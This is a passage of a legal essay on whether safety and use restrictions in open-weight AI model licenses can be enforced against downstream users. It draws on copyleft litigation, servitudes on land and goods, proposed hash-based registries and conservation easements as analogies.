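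Supporters of RAIL licenses see part of this problem too. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) sorts 77 clauses from seven licenses into 22 types. It recommends standard clauses that developers can adapt to fields such as medicine, because the variety may confuse users and weaken the licenses' effect. Standard wording would also let a court ruling on one license help explain the others. But a broad ban would still be imprecise. A breach would be much easier to prove in court if the license instead required a filter that blocks at least 95% of the requests in a named test.

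### Who has the right to sue

A may sue C for breaking the license, but it doesn't have to. It might decide not to because C is a valuable business partner. A lawsuit would also give C a reason to argue that A owns no copyright in M, and if the court agreed, A's license would be weaker against everyone else.

Cost is a less convincing explanation. Henderson and Lemley point out that some companies with these terms are among the largest in the world. They also expect that some lawyers would take cases about serious harm for free, and that courts could award legal fees to a developer that won.

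The water company has no contract with A or C and no copyright in M. It can sue the attacker, and perhaps C for negligence, but those claims don't depend on A's license. Public authorities also rely on law outside the license. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's unfair competition statute, so the city didn't need to be a party to any model license.

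The water company might still claim to be a third-party beneficiary of the license. The most important copyleft case testing such a claim is the Software Freedom Conservancy's lawsuit against Vizio, a television manufacturer. The nonprofit bought Vizio televisions from 2018 onward and asked for the source code of the GPL software in them. heise online's *TV Software* reports that Vizio repeatedly sent code that was incomplete or could not be compiled into a working program.

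The Software Freedom Conservancy sued Vizio in 2021 as a buyer of its televisions, without relying on any copyright. The Conservancy says it wants no money, only an order that Vizio hand over the code. Lawyers call an order to do what a contract requires "specific performance." It avoids the problem of calculating the losses of a licensor who charges nothing.

In December 2023 a California court refused to end the case early, as DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) explains. The court also held that federal copyright law did not displace the contract claim. The judge in Jacobsen's case had reached the opposite conclusion about his contract claim, which concerned the copying and distribution of his files. The Conservancy wanted Vizio to hand over source code, an additional act that copyright law doesn't require of anyone. A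 duty to run a filter resembles the Conservancy's claim more than Jacobsen's because it also requires an additional act.

In 2023 the court did not decide whether television buyers are beneficiaries of the GPL. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* reports that in February 2026 the court called the question unsettled and left it for a jury, because the answer depends partly on disputed evidence about what the license was intended to do. The Conservancy also argues that Vizio directly promised it the source code, because a menu on the televisions offered the code on request and a Conservancy employee accepted the offer. The parties disagree about who requested the code and when. The jury trial is scheduled to start on August 10, 2026, according to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial*.

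In December 2025 the court ruled on one point, holding that version 2 of the GPL doesn't require Vizio to let buyers reinstall modified software on their televisions. The Conservancy called the ruling irrelevant, saying it had never claimed the televisions must keep working after such changes. A court may likewise enforce a duty in a safety license only as far as its wording goes. A duty to "supply" a filter, for example, might not include a duty to keep it switched on.

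Even a complete victory for the Conservancy would help the water company only indirectly. Under the GPL, distributors must offer source code to people who receive the software, so a television buyer can at least claim to be an intended recipient. The water company never received M. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court required an outsider to show that benefiting them was a motivating purpose of the contract, not just that the parties knew the outsider would benefit. A particular victim probably could not meet that test by relying on a general ban on illegal uses.

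A could solve this by stating in the license that anyone injured by a breach may enforce the license. The water company would then have standing to sue over its $10 million loss, so the threat of damages would become real. But C could face claims from strangers all over the world and would probably choose another model. A narrower option is to name one organization as enforcer, somewhat as a conservation easement names a land trust. The organization could ask for specific performance, as the Conservancy does, without proving a financial loss.

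### What copyleft lawsuits have achieved

Courts and settlements have given copyleft licenses some force. FOSS Force describes the first American lawsuit over the GPL, which the Software Freedom Law Center brought against Monsoon Multimedia in September 2007. Monsoon sold devices containing a GPL program called BusyBox, allegedly without making its source code available. The case ended about a month later, after Monsoon agreed to publish the code, appoint a compliance officer and notify its customers.

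Jacobsen's case also ended in a settlement. Neuburger (2010), in *Landmark Open Source Lawsuit Ends with Settlement*, reports that Katzer's company agreed to pay $100,000 and to stop misusing the software, under a permanent injunction. The trial court had already ruled that the owner of a freely distributed program can still seek copyright damages. Meeker (2010), in *Jacobsen v. Katzer Settled*, considers the Federal Circuit's opinion the bigger victory and notes that the injunction would have carried more weight as precedent if Jacobsen had won it in court.

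A French court awarded a larger sum. Entr'Ouvert, a small software company, offered its Lasso program under either the GPL or a paid commercial license. The telecommunications company Orange used Lasso in a government web portal without complying with the GPL. In February 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal found that Orange had infringed Entr'Ouvert's copyright and awarded €500,000 for economic loss, plus further damages. Because Entr'Ouvert sold commercial licenses, it could argue that Orange should have bought one.

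Developers of open-weight models can use that argument for commercial terms but rarely for safety terms. If C exceeds a revenue threshold, A can claim the fee C would have paid for a separate agreement. But A usually wouldn't have sold permission to attack a water company at any price, so there is no equivalent fee to claim. The Monsoon settlement is a more useful precedent for safety, since a company that had ignored its duties agreed to perform them and to put someone in charge of compliance.

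All three defendants were businesses that distributed or installed the software for customers, so the plaintiffs could inspect the software and identify whom to sue. In the example, C fits this description best, and an anonymous user like D fits it worst.

### The enforcement record of model licenses

Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no AI model developer had sued for money or an injunction to enforce its terms of use. Some had suspended accounts on their own platforms, but that works only for models that customers use through the developer's service. Henderson and Lemley thought there were perfect test cases, because many people had used versions of Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without consent, which the licenses of such models almost always prohibit. They suspect that developers hold back because their legal position is uncertain.

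Meta responded in the same way to a military use of Llama. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from a People's Liberation Army institute, had built a military chatbot from an early Llama model. Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorized and violated its acceptable use policy. The statement did not remove the model from the researchers' computers, and a lawsuit would have needed a court willing to act against a foreign military institute. A few days later, Meta announced that it would let American defense agencies and their contractors use Llama, making an exception to its ban on military use.

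A dispute in March 2026 concerned a commercial term and ended quickly. The software company Cursor released a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that the model was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Users noticed a reference to Kimi in the model's internal name. The Kimi license requires products above a revenue threshold to display the Kimi model's name, and some Moonshot employees publicly questioned whether Cursor had complied. Moonshot AI then announced that Cursor had used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership. Cursor acknowledged that it should have mentioned Kimi at the start.

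Publicity worked far better on Cursor, which has customers and a reputation among programmers, than on the Chinese military researchers. But a missing credit in a popular product is easier to find than a missing filter in a company's private system. The Cursor dispute also ended without a ruling on whether Moonshot AI could have enforced the term.

### Do the terms deter companies anyway?

Supporters of RAIL licenses reply that terms can work without lawsuits. A company with a legal department usually reads the license before it uses a model, and its lawyers may reject a prohibited project even if the developer is unlikely to sue. An employee who objects to the project can also cite the license. McDuff and colleagues add that developers can write restrictions faster than legislatures can, and can fit them to a particular model's weaknesses. For example, a translation model that makes many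 mistakes may be fine for holiday reading but dangerous for medical documents.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly about developers. McDuff and colleagues counted 209 models with RAIL licenses on Hugging Face in September 2022 and 41,700 in January 2024, when they made up 24% of licensed models. RAIL licenses ranked behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses by downloads. The researchers also interviewed four people who had released AI projects under such terms about what they expected the restrictions to achieve. None of this measures whether a company that downloaded a model changed its plans because of the license.

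There is some indirect evidence that company lawyers pay attention to license terms. Willison argued that Llama's restrictions became a liability as competing models appeared, which would not have happened if lawyers ignored them. But a company that avoids a restricted model can build the same product with an unrestricted one. Jewitt and colleagues also found in their audits that programmers routinely drop license terms, though the audits did not separate large companies from hobbyists. A better test would be to ask companies that use a restricted model which projects their lawyers rejected because of the license, and whether the companies then went ahead with a different model.

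## Why courts resist restrictions that follow goods

A license may influence a company whose lawyers read it, but D downloaded M without seeing any license. A has no contract with D and may have no copyright in M. Under land law, a restriction can bind a new owner who never agreed to it. Since the 1850s, people have asked courts to apply the same rule to ships, tobacco, books and other goods, but courts have mostly refused.

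### The garden in Leicester Square

In 1808 a landowner named Tulk sold the garden in the middle of London's Leicester Square but kept several of the houses around it. The buyer, Elms, promised on behalf of himself and later owners to maintain the garden and keep it free of buildings. After several more sales, Moxhay owned the garden and claimed the right to build on it. His own deed contained no such promise, but he admitted he had known about Elms's promise when he bought the land.

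In *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), Lord Cottenham, sitting in the High Court of Chancery, upheld an order that stopped Moxhay from building on a garden. Tulk had sold the garden to Elms, who promised not to build on it. Lord Cottenham reasoned that land costs less when the buyer may not build on it. If the promise bound only Elms, Elms could have resold the garden the next day for a higher price to someone who was free to build. Tulk could then never have sold the garden without risking the value of his houses.

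The argument about price is weaker for a free model. Nobody pays less for M because of its restrictions, so B can't make a quick profit by passing on a copy without them.

Another English judge, Lord Brougham, had taken a stricter view in *Keppell v. Bailey* (1834). He feared that if owners could attach obligations "of a novel kind" to land, buyers could hardly know what they were getting. Van Houweling reads *Tulk* as a different answer to the same worry. Lord Brougham wanted to limit the kinds of restriction that could bind a buyer, while Lord Cottenham asked whether the buyer in the case knew about the restriction.

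Courts came to enforce an equitable servitude only if the original parties intended the restriction to bind later owners and the later owner had notice of it. The restriction must also "touch and concern" the land, which roughly means that it must relate to how people use the land. English courts also require that the restriction benefit other land, as Tulk's restriction benefited his houses, and that it be negative, meaning that the owner can comply by not doing something. The barrister Gasztowicz points out that these two English requirements fit the facts of *Tulk* but played no part in Lord Cottenham's reasoning.

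American law has become more flexible about restrictions on land. The current Restatement, an influential summary of property law, drops the "touch and concern" test and lets people enforce servitudes without owning land that benefits from them. Van Houweling attributes much of this change to public land records, which let buyers find restrictions before they pay.

### Why bans bind buyers and chores usually don't

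Elms had promised to leave the garden open, repair the iron railings, and let Tulk's tenants have keys in return for a reasonable rent. The order against Moxhay only forbade him to use the land as anything except an open garden, and didn't make him repair the railings.

English courts later turned this difference into a rule. In *Rhone v. Stephens* (1994), the House of Lords refused to make the new owner of a house repair a roof that covered part of the cottage next door, although an earlier owner had promised to maintain it. The judgment, which legalguide.ie's *Contracts & Title* reproduces in part, explains that a negative restriction takes away a right the owner would otherwise have. A buyer then receives less than full ownership because the seller had already given part of it up. A duty to repair a roof, which takes away no such right, makes the new owner perform somebody else's promise,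 and this contradicts the rule that a contract binds only the people who made it.

Positive duties also raise practical problems that prohibitions don't. A court can easily order someone to stop building, and that person loses only the chance to build. Repairs may cost any amount, and a court might have to supervise them for years. American courts still accept some positive duties on land, such as a duty to maintain a fence. D'Onfro reports that the United States and Israel are unusual in this, and that most legal systems allow positive duties only in leases and a few essential matters between neighbors, such as the upkeep of a shared wall.

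### Ships, tobacco and Russian oil shares

English courts first extended this reasoning from land to a ship. In *De Mattos v. Gibson* (1858), a lender took a mortgage on a ship, knowing that the owner had already chartered it to someone else. The court ordered the lender not to interfere with the charter. Lord Justice Knight Bruce stated the principle broadly, saying that someone who acquires property "by gift or purchase", knowing that the previous owner had contracted with a third person to use it in a particular way, may not cause that person "material damage" by using it in a way inconsistent with the contract (quoted in full in MacCormack, 1960, *Privity of Contract*).

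The principle would help A in some respects. It covers gifts, so it doesn't matter that M was free, and it concerns how the new holder uses the thing. But A would have to show material damage, and A may lose nothing when D runs M without a filter.

Manufacturers soon tried to use the principle to control retail prices. The tobacco company Taddy attached notices to its boxes that set minimum prices and declared that anyone who accepted the goods agreed to them. A retailer that knew about the notices sold the tobacco for less. In *Taddy v. Sterious* (1904), the court held that "conditions of this kind do not run with goods". Later that year another court ruled the same way against a maker of shoe heel pads that had printed its price inside the box lid. MacCormack argues that these cases leave Knight Bruce's principle intact, because they concerned the resale price of goods and his principle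 concerned their use. That distinction is fair, and most safety terms concern use.

The principle had its greatest success in the Privy Council's *Lord Strathcona Steamship Co., Ltd. v. Dominion Coal Co., Ltd* (1925). In 1914, a coal company chartered a ship for ten years. The ship changed hands several times, and the company that owned it from 1920 refused to honor the charter, although it had accepted the ship subject to the charter's terms. The Privy Council treated this buyer as a constructive trustee (someone the law requires to hold property partly for another's benefit) and forbade it to use the ship inconsistently with the charter. MacCormack finds it impossible to tell whether the case was decided on the ground that the buyer knew of the charter, that it had accepted the charter's terms, or that the coal company still had an interest in the ship.

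A later judge, in *Port Line v. Ben Line* (1958), thought the decision was wrong. Port Line had chartered a ship until about September 1957. During the charter, the owner sold the ship to Ben Line and chartered it back so that Port Line could keep using it. The government then requisitioned the ship for about three months during the Suez crisis, and Port Line claimed the compensation that Ben Line received.

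Mr Justice Diplock rejected the claim. He held that even if *Strathcona* was right, it applied only to buyers who actually knew of the charterer's rights when they bought the ship. Ben Line knew that a charter existed but had never read it. Diplock also held that a charterer could stop uses inconsistent with the charter but could not require the ship to carry its goods. MacCormack objects that Diplock could have rejected Port Line's claim on these grounds without saying *Strathcona* was wrong. The objection is convincing because the buyers in the two cases knew different things about the charters and the charterers wanted different remedies.

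*Law Debenture v. Ural Caspian* (1993) concerned shares, which are intangible, and an obligation much like a flow-down clause. Shareholders had sold companies with claims to property lost in the Russian Revolution. The buyer promised that the companies would hand over any compensation, and that it would obtain the same promise from the next buyer. It then sold the shares without obtaining that promise. Mr Justice Hoffmann held that the *De Mattos* principle could at most stop a later buyer from acting inconsistently with the original contract, and could not make that buyer pay.

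A developer would face the same difficulty. If B passes M to C without the license, A can sue B for breaking its promise. But under this line of English cases, A cannot make C perform B's positive duties, even if C knows all this.

### American courts and the one-dollar book

American courts were at least as reluctant to enforce such restrictions. In *John D. Park & Sons v. Hartman* (1907), a drug maker tried to enforce its price rules against a discount dealer that knew about them but had never agreed to them. The Sixth Circuit accepted that such an obligation might follow land but refused to attach it to "a mere chattel", meaning a movable thing.

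D'Onfro finds few exceptions. In one, *Nadell v. Grasso* (1959), a company bought damaged containers of Kraft fruit salad and agreed to repackage the contents so that customers wouldn't associate them with Kraft. It resold the containers to a second company, which sold the fruit salad without repackaging it. A California court enforced the agreement against the second company, mainly to protect Kraft's reputation. California's Court of Appeal has since read the decision as allowing some servitudes on goods.

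A model that helps an attacker might also embarrass the company whose name it carries. But that risk to reputation would support a duty to remove A's name from an unfiltered version at least as well as a duty to keep the filter.

Copyright and patent owners also tried to use their rights to control goods after sale. One publisher printed a notice in a novel that the retail price was one dollar and that selling it for less would infringe the copyright. Macy's sold it for 89 cents. In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the publisher's right to sell copies didn't include a right to set the price of later sales by printing a notice. Under this rule, called exhaustion, an authorized sale ends the copyright or patent owner's control over the later use or resale of that item.

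The Court had already applied the same idea to patented coffin lids in 1873. In 1912, however, it let the maker of a mimeograph, an early copying machine, require buyers to use only its ink and paper. It overruled that decision in 1917.

Mallinckrodt sold hospitals a patented device that delivered a radioactive mist to patients' lungs, and marked it "Single Use Only". Hospitals sent used devices to Medipart for sterilization and then reused them. In *Mallinckrodt v. Medipart* (1992), the Federal Circuit held that this reuse could infringe the patent if the sale was validly conditional on single use. The restriction had a plausible safety purpose, so it is closer to a filter duty than a fixed book price is.

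The Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark sold printer toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. Impression Products bought empties, refilled them and sold them. The Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in each cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge, however clearly it had stated the restriction. Lexmark could still sue customers who broke their contracts, but Impression Products had made no contract with it. Chief Justice Roberts gave the example of a shop that repairs and sells used cars, which could hardly operate if the makers of thousands of parts could sue it over restrictions on how those parts are used.

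### A file that people must copy to use

These cases concern objects that one person hands to another. When B sends M to C over the internet, B keeps its file and C receives a new copy, which exhaustion doesn't cover.

Monsanto had patented soybeans that survive a common weedkiller. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought ordinary soybeans from a grain elevator, planted them, sprayed the field and saved seeds from the plants that survived. He argued that earlier sales had exhausted Monsanto's patent. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously held that exhaustion let him eat the beans, feed them to animals or resell them, but not grow new patented beans from them. Otherwise, Monsanto could have sold its invention only once before buyers began producing it themselves.

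Uploading or downloading M makes a new copy, so if A has a copyright in M, anyone who does either needs A's permission, just as Bowman needed Monsanto's. Someone who gives away a hard drive with M on it makes no new copy and has a stronger argument that they don't need permission.

Whether running M requires a license is a harder question. In *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that loading software into a computer's memory makes a copy that can infringe copyright. D'Onfro describes the result as special treatment for software. The user of a secondhand program may need a license, even though anyone may read a secondhand book without permission. In 2008 another appeals court found that some data stays in memory too briefly to count as a copy.

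The Supreme Court limited its decision in *Bowman* for a similar reason. It left open cases where self-copying is a necessary but incidental step in using an item for another purpose. It cited the statutory exception for running a program, the same one C might invoke after losing its license. D could try that argument too, and *MDY* suggests that running M without a filter wouldn't infringe copyright anyway.

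Van Houweling offers a reason for treating distributors and ordinary users differently. Courts have long enforced restrictions against licensees that manufacture patented goods while refusing to enforce similar restrictions against buyers of those goods. A manufacturer needs permission to make the goods and expects to read the terms, whereas a buyer mainly notices the goods themselves.

*General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938) does not fit this account well, because the Court held a buyer liable. A manufacturer licensed to make amplifiers only for radio sold some for use in movie theaters. The buyer knew the sale was outside the license, so the Court held that it had infringed the patents too. On Van Houweling's reading, this buyer could hardly complain of a hidden restriction. If weights had copyright protection, a developer could make the same argument against a hosting company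 that knowingly obtained a model from someone who had no right to supply it.

If A has no copyright or patent in M, D needs no defense based on exhaustion.

### Nearly a century of argument

The legal scholar Zechariah Chafee began the modern debate in 1928 with an article that favored enforcing some servitudes on goods. Writing again in 1956, he was less enthusiastic, and warned courts to consider the value of letting goods move freely before they imposed "novel burdens" on later holders. In 2004 Glen Robinson argued for enforcement, on the grounds that the traditional hostility to servitudes makes little sense when software licenses already have much the same effect.

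Van Houweling's first objection is that buyers need time and effort to learn what the restrictions are. Lack of notice can't explain the old cases, because the restriction was usually printed on the goods. But people don't study labels. In a 1917 case about record players, the Supreme Court remarked that few buyers would read the maker's notice and even fewer could understand it. A buyer may spend days checking the title to a house, but it would be wasteful to do the same for a record player. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent articles, praises Christina Mulligan for showing that this difference makes it sensible to treat goods differently from land.

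Robinson replies that the problem disappears if the law enforces only restrictions that buyers have been told about. Van Houweling thinks this overlooks how long it takes to read and understand the restrictions, compared with what most goods are worth. For models, each is partly right. A company that spends six months building a product on a model can pay a lawyer to spend an afternoon on the license, but a student who tries ten models in an evening can't spend 20 minutes on each license, because that would take more than three hours.

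She also worries about control by past owners. A restriction on land can outlast its purpose, and it may be hard to find everyone who would have to agree to end it. Merged models make this harder, because a developer who merges ten restricted models may need releases from ten companies, some of which may no longer exist. Defenders of servitudes answer that courts can modify or end obsolete restrictions, as they do for land. But that requires a lawsuit, and few people will sue for the right to change a filter when they could switch to another model.

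Van Houweling's remaining concern is that servitudes can also harm outsiders. Many of the restrictions in the old cases kept prices high for customers who had no say in the terms. Courts could strike down harmful terms and enforce the rest, as the Restatement proposes for land. Safety terms have the best claim to being enforced under such a test, since their main purpose is to protect outsiders.

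D'Onfro thinks the debate has moved on without courts noticing. Her main example is Tamko, which sells roofing shingles in a wrapper printed with contract terms. The terms are written to bind the owner of the building, and even some people who buy the house after a roofer has installed the shingles. A homeowner who objects may return unopened packages, but this option is of little use after installation. Tamko has repeatedly won in court when enforcing these terms. In one case the Eleventh Circuit reasoned that the roofer had accepted them as the homeowner's agent. Lawyers on both sides argued about contract law and hardly mentioned the old rule against servitudes on goods.

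The same reasoning could bind some people who never see a model license. If a hospital hires a consultant who downloads M and clicks "I agree", a court might hold the hospital to the license. That reasoning wouldn't bind D, because nobody accepted the license on D's behalf.

D'Onfro wants courts to reject servitudes on goods, however companies describe them, or failing that, to apply the stricter rules for land. She expects such terms to spread quickly because adding them costs a company almost nothing. Mulligan (2018) gives another reason for suspicion in *Licenses and the Property/Contract Interface*. Because one company writes the license for a very large number of users, a slightly unfair term can be worth a lot to the company even though each user loses too little to fight it.

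Klerman and Bechtold, in *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited* (2024), reply that scholars should ask which institutions would make servitudes on goods useful, rather than whether to ban them all. Donald Kochan's 2025 review of their article, also on Jotwell, adds that because an owner may refuse to sell a thing or may destroy it, the owner should also be free to sell it with conditions. Kochan imagines a painting that must stay in the frame the artist chose. Later buyers might pay more for it because the restriction helps prove that nobody has removed the frame.

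The review also argues that sellers will avoid pointless restrictions, because restrictions usually lower the price. This argument holds for paintings but not for a free model, because a restriction can't lower its price.

### Could a servitude on M bind D?

The table applies the elements of an equitable servitude to M, on the generous assumption that a court would consider extending them beyond land.

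| Element | Application to M | Does D's case satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to bind later holders | A can state this in the license | Yes |
| Notice | D downloaded M from a mirror site that had dropped the license | No, unless D already knew the terms |
| Connection to the asset | Use bans and filter duties concern how people run M | Yes |
| Benefit to property that the enforcer holds (England) | A has no neighboring land and perhaps no right in the weights | Doubtful |
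| Negative burden (England) | D can obey a ban by doing nothing, but must set up a filter | Yes for a ban, probably not for a filter duty |

In the example, D would owe A nothing because D had no notice. Suppose instead that D read the license on A's page and went to the mirror site to avoid the filter duty. D would then resemble Moxhay, who knew about the restriction and hoped that his own deed had freed him from it. On the widest reading of *De Mattos* and *Strathcona*, an English court might forbid D to use M in the ways the license bans.

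Diplock's version of the rule requires actual knowledge when the person acquires the property. A general suspicion that models often come with terms wouldn't be enough, just as Ben Line's knowledge of a charter it hadn't read wasn't enough. If D learned about the license a week after downloading M, that copy would probably stay free of it, but a second download might not.

Therefore, only the bans on certain uses, such as attacking infrastructure or giving medical advice, could bind D. D probably couldn't inherit a duty to install updates, report misuse, label outputs or pass the license on. A might reword the filter duty as a ban on running M without a filter, since D could comply by not running M. But English courts look at the substance of an obligation, and anyone who wants to use M would have to install a second program and keep it working.

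An American court would be more open to the filter duty if M were land, because American law allows positive duties to follow land. For goods, D could cite *Hartman* against the duty, and A would have to persuade a court to extend the California fruit salad case.

A more basic difficulty in both countries is that a servitude is a burden on property, and if nobody owns the weights as such, it is unclear what the restriction would attach to. Moxhay received the same land that Elms had promised not to build on, whereas D received a new copy of the weights, on a drive that D bought from a computer shop.

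A might instead have had a tort claim against D if D had deliberately persuaded B to break its contract and supply an unfiltered copy. That claim requires D to have known about the contract and caused the breach, and D did neither.

### A public registry of restricted models

Klerman and Bechtold propose solving the notice problem with registries like those for land, ships and motor vehicles. A seller who wanted a restriction to bind later owners would have to register it, and a buyer could find it by scanning a code or electronic tag on the item. The seller would also have to keep its contact details up to date so that an owner could negotiate a release. It would have to pay a fee at registration and at each renewal, so restrictions that nobody valued would lapse.

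They describe the fee as a tax on the information costs that a restriction imposes on other people. If 10,000 people each spend five minutes checking the terms of M, and their time is worth $60 an hour, the terms cost them $50,000. If A had to pay about that much, it would have a reason to leave out terms that do little good. But a safety term also benefits people who never use M, and A receives nothing for that benefit. The fee could therefore discourage useful safety terms, and a registry for models might reasonably waive the fee for those terms.

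A hash is the obvious substitute for a tag on a file. A program computes this short string of characters from the file's contents, and identical files always have the same hash. If A registered the hash of M, D could compute the hash of the file from the mirror site, look it up and find A's license, even though the mirror site had removed it. A hosting site could run the same check automatically on every upload.

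The registry would fail as soon as B fine-tuned M. Changing a single weight from 0.1 to 0.1001 produces a completely different hash, and fine-tuning usually changes far more than that. Compressing the model, merging it with another or even saving the same weights in a different file format also produces a new hash. Land and car registries avoid this problem because a plot stays in the same place when someone builds on it, and a car keeps its identification number when it is repainted. Adapters are an exception among derivative models because users load them alongside the original file, which keeps its hash.

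B could register the hash of its own version and name M as the parent, so that anyone who looked up B's model would also find A's license. This works only if B cooperates, so it would help careful businesses but wouldn't catch the people who drop licenses now. The registry could instead compare models by similarity, but that would give a buyer only an estimate of where a model came from.

A registry also does not bind anyone by itself. The law holds buyers of land responsible for what the records contain, but Diplock was unwilling to treat commercial buyers as knowing what they could have found out. A legislature would have to require people who download models to search the registry, and make registered restrictions bind them whether they search or not.

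In *Property Without Law*, Bechtold, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues propose using smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) to create property rights free of legal restraints. A smart contract could withhold the key to an encrypted copy of M until the recipient accepted A's terms. But once the recipient had decrypted the file, it could send anyone an unencrypted copy that the program could not control.

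## How conservation easements bind later landowners

Legislatures have already passed laws that make one kind of registered restriction, the conservation easement, bind landowners who never agreed to it. According to McLaughlin (2022), these easements cover more than forty million acres in the United States. Many of the properties have since changed hands, so there is some evidence on whether such duties last.

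### Why land trusts needed a statute

Suppose Ruth promises a land trust in a distant city that nobody will build on her farm, then sells the farm to Omar. Under the traditional rules, the trust would probably lose if it sued Omar for building on it.

The main obstacle to binding later landowners is that the land trust owns no neighboring land. Pidot's *Reinventing Conservation Easements*, a 2005 policy report, explains that the common law generally prohibited permanent restrictions that didn't benefit a nearby owner, because judges didn't want the "dead hand" of a past owner to control later ones. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy adds that courts doubted anyone could predict what later generations would need. Enforcement is also more convenient with a neighbor than with a distant organization, because the neighbor can see a violation and has a house that may lose value, and the restricted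 land's owner knows where to go to buy a release.

Courts also recognized only a few kinds of negative easement, such as a right to light, and a view of open fields was not among them. If the trust closed, it might be unable to transfer its right to another trust. The old objections to positive duties would apply to a duty to maintain a hedge.

In 1981 a national body that drafts model laws for the states completed the Uniform Conservation Easement Act. Burnett (2013), who served on the drafting committee, recalls in *The Uniform Conservation Easement Act* that the Act was meant only to "sweep away common law impediments". It lists the old objections and declares a conservation easement valid despite each of them. *What Is a Conservation Easement?* reports that 24 states had statutes based partly on the Act by 2015, and the other 26 had statutes of their own.

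### The working parts of the Uniform Act

Only a government body or a charity with a conservation purpose can hold a conservation easement. A farmer couldn't grant one to a rival who wanted less competition. This rule excludes most of the price-fixing schemes that made courts suspicious of restrictions on goods.

The holder must also agree to take the easement. In the version Minnesota enacted, neither side has any right or duty under the easement until the holder accepts it and records the acceptance. Holders have good reason to refuse some offers. Pidot considers easements liabilities for their holders, because holders can't sell them but must pay for monitoring indefinitely.

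Recording puts the easement in the public land records, where Omar's lawyer should find it before Omar buys the farm. The easement doesn't affect rights that other people already had in the farm. A bank with an earlier mortgage, for example, isn't bound unless it consents.

Ruth can give a second organization a "third-party right of enforcement", which lets it sue without being the holder. The organization must be eligible to hold easements, so an injured neighbor wouldn't qualify. The Act also lets the landowner, the holder and anyone with authority under another law go to court. Jay (2022) notes that Maine and Connecticut expressly let their attorneys general enforce easements. A Utah statute (Utah Legislature, 1985) lets a holder obtain an injunction and damages, and enter the land at reasonable times to check compliance.

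An easement can require actions as well as prohibit them. The magazine Bay Nature reports that some agricultural easements require the owner to farm the land, but Pidot cautions that an easement generally can't require farming forever. A requirement to run a filter on a model could meet the same difficulty if the filter became too expensive.

Under the Act, an easement lasts forever unless its text sets a shorter term. North Dakota is the only state that doesn't allow perpetual easements. It limits easements to 99 years, which makes them ineligible for federal tax benefits.

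England adopted a similar device in the Environment Act 2021. A landowner can make a conservation covenant with a "responsible body", which may be a public authority, a charity or, in some cases, a company that the government has approved. The covenant can impose positive duties on later owners, and the responsible body does not need to own land nearby. If that body loses its approval and no other body replaces it, the covenant passes to the government as custodian.

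### What the landowner gets in return

Suppose an appraiser values Ruth's farm at $1 million without the easement and $600,000 with it. She can sell the easement for up to $400,000, or donate it and deduct $400,000 from her taxable income. If she could use the whole deduction at a tax rate of 30%, it would save her $120,000. *Rethinking the Perpetual Nature of Conservation Easements* (McLaughlin, 2005) sets out the conditions for the deduction, which include donating the easement permanently to a qualified organization for a conservation purpose.

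Omar is compensated too, because he pays less for the farm. This weakens the argument in *Conservation Easements Perpetuate Inequitable Land Holdings* (Reynolds, 2026) that easements unduly burden later owners. It doesn't address the paper's other complaint, that the tax benefits go mainly to white landowners.

The deduction also attracts abuse, because a bigger claimed loss produces a bigger deduction. Bay Nature describes developers who donated easements over the fairways of their own golf communities. *Organic Conservation Easements on Working Agricultural Lands* (Pessar, 2022) cites preliminary tax figures showing that donations rose from $1.1 billion in 2013 to $3.2 billion in 2014. Congress later passed a law against abusive deals, according to *Upholding conservation easements* by the Land Trust Alliance, the national association of land trusts.

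### How well holders monitor and enforce

In 1999 the Bay Area Open Space Council, an alliance of organizations that manage open land around San Francisco, studied local easements and their holders. According to Bay Nature, only about half of the holders had good inventories of the land they protected, and holders regularly visited only about half of the properties. Private land trusts and one county district did best, while state and federal agencies did worst. Owners also broke the terms more often than the researchers expected.

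The study is old and covers one region, but limited staff is still a problem. Kazer, Rissman and colleagues (2022) report in *Managing Landowner Succession on Conservation Easements* that many holders rely more on voluntary compliance than on active monitoring and enforcement.

*Land trust defense and enforcement of conserved areas* (Rissman and Butsic, 2010) draws on a national survey of 205 land trusts from the summer of 2008. Nearly half had faced at least one violation or legal challenge, but only 23 had faced one that cost more than $5,000, not counting staff time. Those 23 trusts reported 43 such disputes, which cost them $1.6 million in total. There was about one such dispute for every 279 easements. Staff reported winning 14 disputes, settling 21 and losing one, with 11 unresolved. These counts are only approximate, since they add up to 47 instead of 43.

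Newer figures come from Terrafirma, an insurer that more than 500 land trusts own. Land Trust Alliance's *Safeguarding conservation* explains that it helps pay their legal costs. The Alliance's *2025 Trends Briefing* (2025) reports that between March 2013 and October 2025 Terrafirma paid over $9.2 million for more than 350 disputes, an average of about $26,000 each, and that it loses about one percent of cases.

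Land trusts' claims to the insurer Terrafirma rose from 1.9 per thousand insured parcels in 2013 to 16.7 in 2024. These figures don't measure how often landowners violate easements, because trusts must report any possible problem immediately, many claims concern trespassers, and violations that nobody notices never become claims. Claims that cost more than $5,000 are a better measure of serious trouble. They rose from 0.5 per thousand parcels in 2013 to 1.4 in 2022, which is still only about one parcel in 700.

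The low loss rate also overstates how well easements hold up, because it includes only disputes that a trust chose to fight and Terrafirma agreed to cover. In the 2008 survey, 26 of the 97 trusts that had faced a violation or challenge would have considered legal action at least once with more money. One staff member told Rissman and Butsic that "often non-enforcement is the answer you come up with." Terrafirma denies about 30% of the claims it reviews, usually because the trust left a problem alone for years. One trust with too few trained staff failed to notice several extra houses, filed its claims two years late and had to pay for major litigation itself.

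### Do later owners cause more trouble?

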